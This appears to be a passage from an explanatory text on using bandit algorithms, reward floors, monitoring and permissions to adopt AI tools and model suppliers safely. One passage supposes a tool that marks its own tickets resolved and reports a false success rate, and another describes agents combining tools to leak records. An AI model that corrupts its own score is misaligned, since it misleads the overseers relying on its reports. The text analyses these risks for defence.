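Such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189 hosted language models from ten providers for more than four months. It sent each model a one-letter prompt every hour and compared the probabilities the model gave to its possible first tokens (words or parts of words) over time. It found 37 likely changes at seven providers. At the provider with the most frequent changes, a model changed about 2.2 times a year. The method detects any systematic difference, including one caused by new hardware, so a detected change doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. Providers often label a model with a fixed version, but users have no practical way to verify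 that it stays the same.

Some changes are deliberate or come from the supplier's staff. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A company that had tested Grok a week before each incident would not have detected the change.

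### How a good record covers later failures

Suppose the support company's new tool resolves 90% of its first 10,000 tasks, and an update then lowers its rate to 40%. Conservative UCB averages all past results, so its estimate would fall slowly. With the narrower bounds used earlier, the algorithm would send the tool about 2,700 more tasks in a row before its safety check switched back to the old configuration. The company would resolve about 1,080 fewer of those tasks than it would have with the old configuration.

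The total would stay above its floor throughout. The tool exceeded the floor by 0.14 per task over its first 10,000 tasks, a surplus of 1,400, and the 2,700 bad tasks would use up only 972 of it. A malicious supplier could build up such a surplus on purpose. The company can remove the surplus by restarting the algorithm periodically, but if the tool is still good, each restart means about 40 fewer resolved tasks, because the old configuration again has to handle about 400 tasks.

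### A floor for any sequence of rewards

Wu and colleagues also studied rewards that follow no fixed distribution. In this adversarial setting, an opponent sets every candidate's reward on every task. The opponent knows the algorithm but cannot predict its random choices. The default always gives the same known reward, μ0.

Their method takes a standard learner for adversarial rewards, which picks options at random with probabilities based on past results. Before task t, it checks whether

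X_1 + … + X_{t−1} ≥ (1 − α)μ0t,

where X_s is the reward actually received on task s. If the inequality holds, even a worthless result would leave the total at or above the floor, so the learner chooses the option. If not, the default handles the task.

The floor therefore holds with certainty for every sequence of rewards, including those from a tool that works well for a year and is then deliberately made to fail.

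The loss depends on how far the learner can fall behind the best single option. Suppose its total reward after t tasks is at most C√t lower. The default is one of the options, so the learner and the default together have earned at least μ0t − C√t, and the budget is at least αμ0t − C√t. Once t is well above C²/(αμ0)², the check no longer blocks the learner. Before that, the company may have to keep using the default and can lose up to one unit of reward per task.

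The penalty for the floor thus grows with 1/(αμ0)², compared with 1/(αμ0) for random rewards with fixed averages. In the running example, these factors are 625 and 25. The proof's other constants are so large that, for two options and δ = 0.05, the penalty could reach about 70 million tasks, so the formula is useful for comparing floors but not for predicting a company's losses. Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof could avoid the square.

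Like GenCB's guarantee, this one doesn't apply to the support company, because its old configuration has no constant reward. The guarantee also fails if the company doesn't observe the true rewards. Even when it holds, a past surplus can offset later failures. After 10,000 tasks at a 90% success rate, the check alone would let the tool fail more than 1,800 times in a row.

Low regret also guarantees less here than it seems to, because regret compares performance with the best single option for the whole run. Suppose the old configuration resolves 80% of tasks, while a new tool resolves 90% of the first 10,000 and 40% of the next 10,000. The old configuration is the best single option, but using the tool for the first 10,000 tasks and then switching back would resolve 85%.

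### Protecting the baseline without knowing the kind of rewards

A company rarely knows whether it faces ordinary chance or an opponent. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, introduced an algorithm in October 2026 that covers both. DUET follows the baseline with some probability and a learner otherwise, starting with equal shares. It adjusts the shares with two tests on the estimated results:

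- If the learner has clearly beaten the baseline, DUET doubles the learner's share.
- If the learner has fallen too far behind the best single option, DUET doubles the shortfall it allows and restarts with a smaller share for the learner.

The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, under both random and adversarial rewards. Expected regret against the best single option grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks under adversarial rewards, and much more slowly under random rewards with one clearly best option. The operator doesn't have to specify the run length or the kind of rewards.

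This protection is weaker than the floor of Wu and colleagues in that it holds only on average over possible runs, at any time fixed in advance, so a single run can do worse.

DUET also requires a baseline that already uses every option with some probability, because it gets part of its information from the baseline's choices. A new tool breaks this condition. Hu and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, such strong protection of the baseline can make regret nearly proportional to the number of tasks.

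The company could redefine its baseline as the old configuration with 1% of tasks going to the new tool. Even if the tool resolved none of them, this baseline would average 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, above the floor of 0.76. DUET would then protect 0.792 instead of 0.80, and its regret bounds would be larger because the new tool's share is so small.

### Suppliers who choose how much quality to deliver

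More suppliers want to save money than to do as much damage as possible. They might, for example, switch to a cheaper model after winning the contract. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this by letting the owner of each option decide how much of its reward to pass on to the buyer.

In the paper's example, one option can deliver a reward of 1 per task and the other 0.8. If their owners compete, the owner of the better option passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets almost every task and keeps about 0.2 per task. If both owners withhold the whole reward, a standard learner uses the two options about equally often, so the owners keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per task, which is more than each earns by competing.

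Braverman and colleagues prove that every learner with low regret against adversarial rewards has this weakness. In some markets, there is an approximate equilibrium (a state where no owner gains much by acting differently) in which the buyer's average reward shrinks towards zero. The owners don't need to see what their rivals deliver. The proof doesn't show that real suppliers would reach this equilibrium, and with many options it requires the best two to be close in quality.

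The old configuration protects the support company from this outcome, because the company controls it and always gets its full performance. A low-regret learner that includes it will average a resolution rate of at least about 80% in the long run, whatever the suppliers do. But a supplier whose tool could resolve 90% has little reason to deliver much more than 80%.

Braverman and colleagues also design a mechanism that gets more from owners. The buyer asks each owner for its option's average reward, gives almost all tasks to the option with the highest reported average, and requires it to deliver the second-highest reported average every time. If it falls short once, the buyer stops using it for the rest of the main run. The buyer reserves a few tasks at the end to reward owners for honest reports. In the long run, the buyer earns the second-best option's average reward, and no mechanism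 can guarantee more in the worst case.

This method suits payments better than answers, because an owner can pay 80% of a dollar but can't resolve 80% of a refund request. It fails if an option's quality changes over time, because all the learning happens at the start.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) uses competition to set the price instead. Providers of language models bid for each query, and the platform excludes any provider whose upper confidence bound on quality is below a threshold. It usually chooses the lowest bid, but gives an advantage to providers it has seldom used. It bases the payment on the other bids. Providers then do best by bidding their honest estimate of their cost.

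This model assumes each provider's quality comes from a fixed distribution, so the analysis doesn't cover a provider that cuts quality after winning. The estimate also averages all past scores. With a threshold of 0.76, a provider that had averaged 0.9 over 10,000 queries could drop to 0.4 for nearly 3,900 more queries before its average fell to the threshold, and the confidence bound would delay detection further.

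A supplier can cut costs by reducing speed as well as accuracy. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a provider that can gain by deliberately slowing its service, which leaves its users worse off.

For the support company, these results favour paying per resolved task rather than per call and ranking suppliers by recent performance, so that a supplier loses money soon after its quality falls. The results also favour keeping the old configuration and at least one rival tool in service, because the next-best option determines how much a supplier has to deliver.

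### Noticing a decline

A router that gives old results less weight reacts faster to changes in a tool. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested this by simulating a decline in Mistral Large, one of three models. After 608 requests, the model's average score fell to 0.75, about 18% below normal. Its price stayed the same, so the decline was visible only in the scores. After another 608 requests, its quality returned to normal.

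Under a medium cost ceiling, the router cut the model's share of requests only from 71% to 50%, although the model had become worse on average than the cheapest one in the pool, which scored 0.793. When the model's quality returned, its share rose only to 54%, and the average reward recovered to 0.863, 97.5% of its earlier level. Without a cost ceiling, the router kept its reward steady by moving requests to the most expensive model, which raised costs by 24%.

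Deeper declines took longer to overcome. In further simulations, 608 requests after the repair were enough to regain 97% of the earlier reward only if the decline had been at most about 17%. With 1,216 requests, the decline could be as large as about 30%.

Forgetting old results fast enough to detect a change in a tool leaves too little evidence to show that the tool meets the floor. In ParetoBandit, the weight of a result halves about every 231 requests, so even a tool that handles every task has the equivalent of only about 670 equally weighted results. For pass/fail rewards, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of ±0.053, which is wider than the 0.04 gap between the baseline and the floor.

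In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), He, Wen and colleagues combine separate tests before admission with continuous monitoring afterwards. They measured companies that host the same open models, and did so again after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest acceptable host changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases in the first period and 2 of 18 in the second. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B performed almost normally on knowledge questions but far worse on multi-step reasoning.

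The FACET router certifies each host separately for each kind of task. Until a host passes, the router sends it test questions and sends customers' requests to a trusted fallback. Afterwards, the router monitors the host's recent results and suspends it if their quality falls.

In simulations where a certified host got worse, monitoring mattered most. When all hosts were re-tested every 400 requests, 14.3% of requests still went to a host below the floor, and when they were re-tested every 1,600, 38.6% did. FACET kept this share between 0.17% and 0.67%. When He and colleagues added FACET's monitor to periodic re-testing, the share was about as low, at 0.3% to 0.5%. Certification helped in a different case, when the cheapest host was bad from the start.

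The certification rule in these simulations could admit a host after 12 results, far too few to establish a 4-point margin. For live use, He and colleagues used a stricter rule with confidence bounds. In a 36-hour live run with 538 requests, FACET moved most traffic to a much cheaper host and cut total costs by 57%. No host declined during that run, so it didn't test whether the monitor would catch a real failure.

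An operator can also check directly whether a tool has changed, before the change affects many customers. The method of Chauvin and colleagues costs about $0.14 a year per model but needs the model's probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints on one large gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the model's output and looks for prompts whose answers change when the model changes slightly. An alarm is a reason to repeat the trial, but it doesn't show whether quality rose or fell.

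### Harms that a reward floor does not price

A floor cannot limit a harm that the reward leaves out, such as leaked customer data. Adding a large penalty to the reward doesn't solve this for rare harms, because the number of tasks needed under Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the reward's range. If a leak counts as −100, estimating the average reward to within 0.04 takes about 12 million tasks instead of 1,150. A trial of 1,150 tasks with no leaks is also weak evidence of safety, since the leak rate could still be 0.26%, or two to three leaks a day at 1,000 tasks a day.

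A loss budget also does not protect against irreversible actions, because returning to the old configuration can make up for lost reward but cannot restore deleted records.

A tool may also corrupt the score. Suppose it can mark its own tickets as resolved and reports a 90% resolution rate when the true rate is 40%. The budget then appears to grow by 0.14 per task but actually shrinks by 0.36. The adversarial rule of Wu and colleagues does not prevent this, because it uses the same scores. A study by He and colleagues found a similar weakness when a biased evaluator overrated a poor host. Test questions with known answers protected admission, and occasional audits against known answers greatly reduced the harm from later declines.

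Some dangers appear only when tools work together. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email can each pass its own trial, but an agent with both can send the records to the wrong person. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents can acquire capabilities that none of them has alone. When the agents belong to different organisations, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can cover. The support company can still restrict what its own agent passes on.

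Limiting these harms requires restricting what a tool can do, whatever its score. Permissions can cap the refund tool at $50 per task and require a person's approval above that. With 50 trial tasks a day, the tool could then mistakenly pay out at most $2,500 a day without approval. Permissions can also block an agent that reads customer records from emailing outsiders. Isolation prevents the tool from accessing the scoring system and the data that the old configuration uses.

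Version pinning means running one fixed version of a tool and treating every update as a new candidate. It is most reliable when the company runs its own copy. With a hosted tool, the company depends on the supplier's promise to keep the version fixed, so it also needs a way to detect changes. Pinning can delay security fixes, so the company has to test these quickly rather than install them untested.

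The same measures make the statistical assumptions more plausible. A pinned tool is more likely to keep the success rate it had in the trial, although the tasks may still change. Isolation helps keep the old configuration at its 80% success rate while the new one runs, and observed rewards are more trustworthy when they come from a scoring system that the tool can't access. Spending caps and the ability to undo actions limit the harm one bad task can do. A loss budget depends on that limit because it counts the worst outcome as zero.
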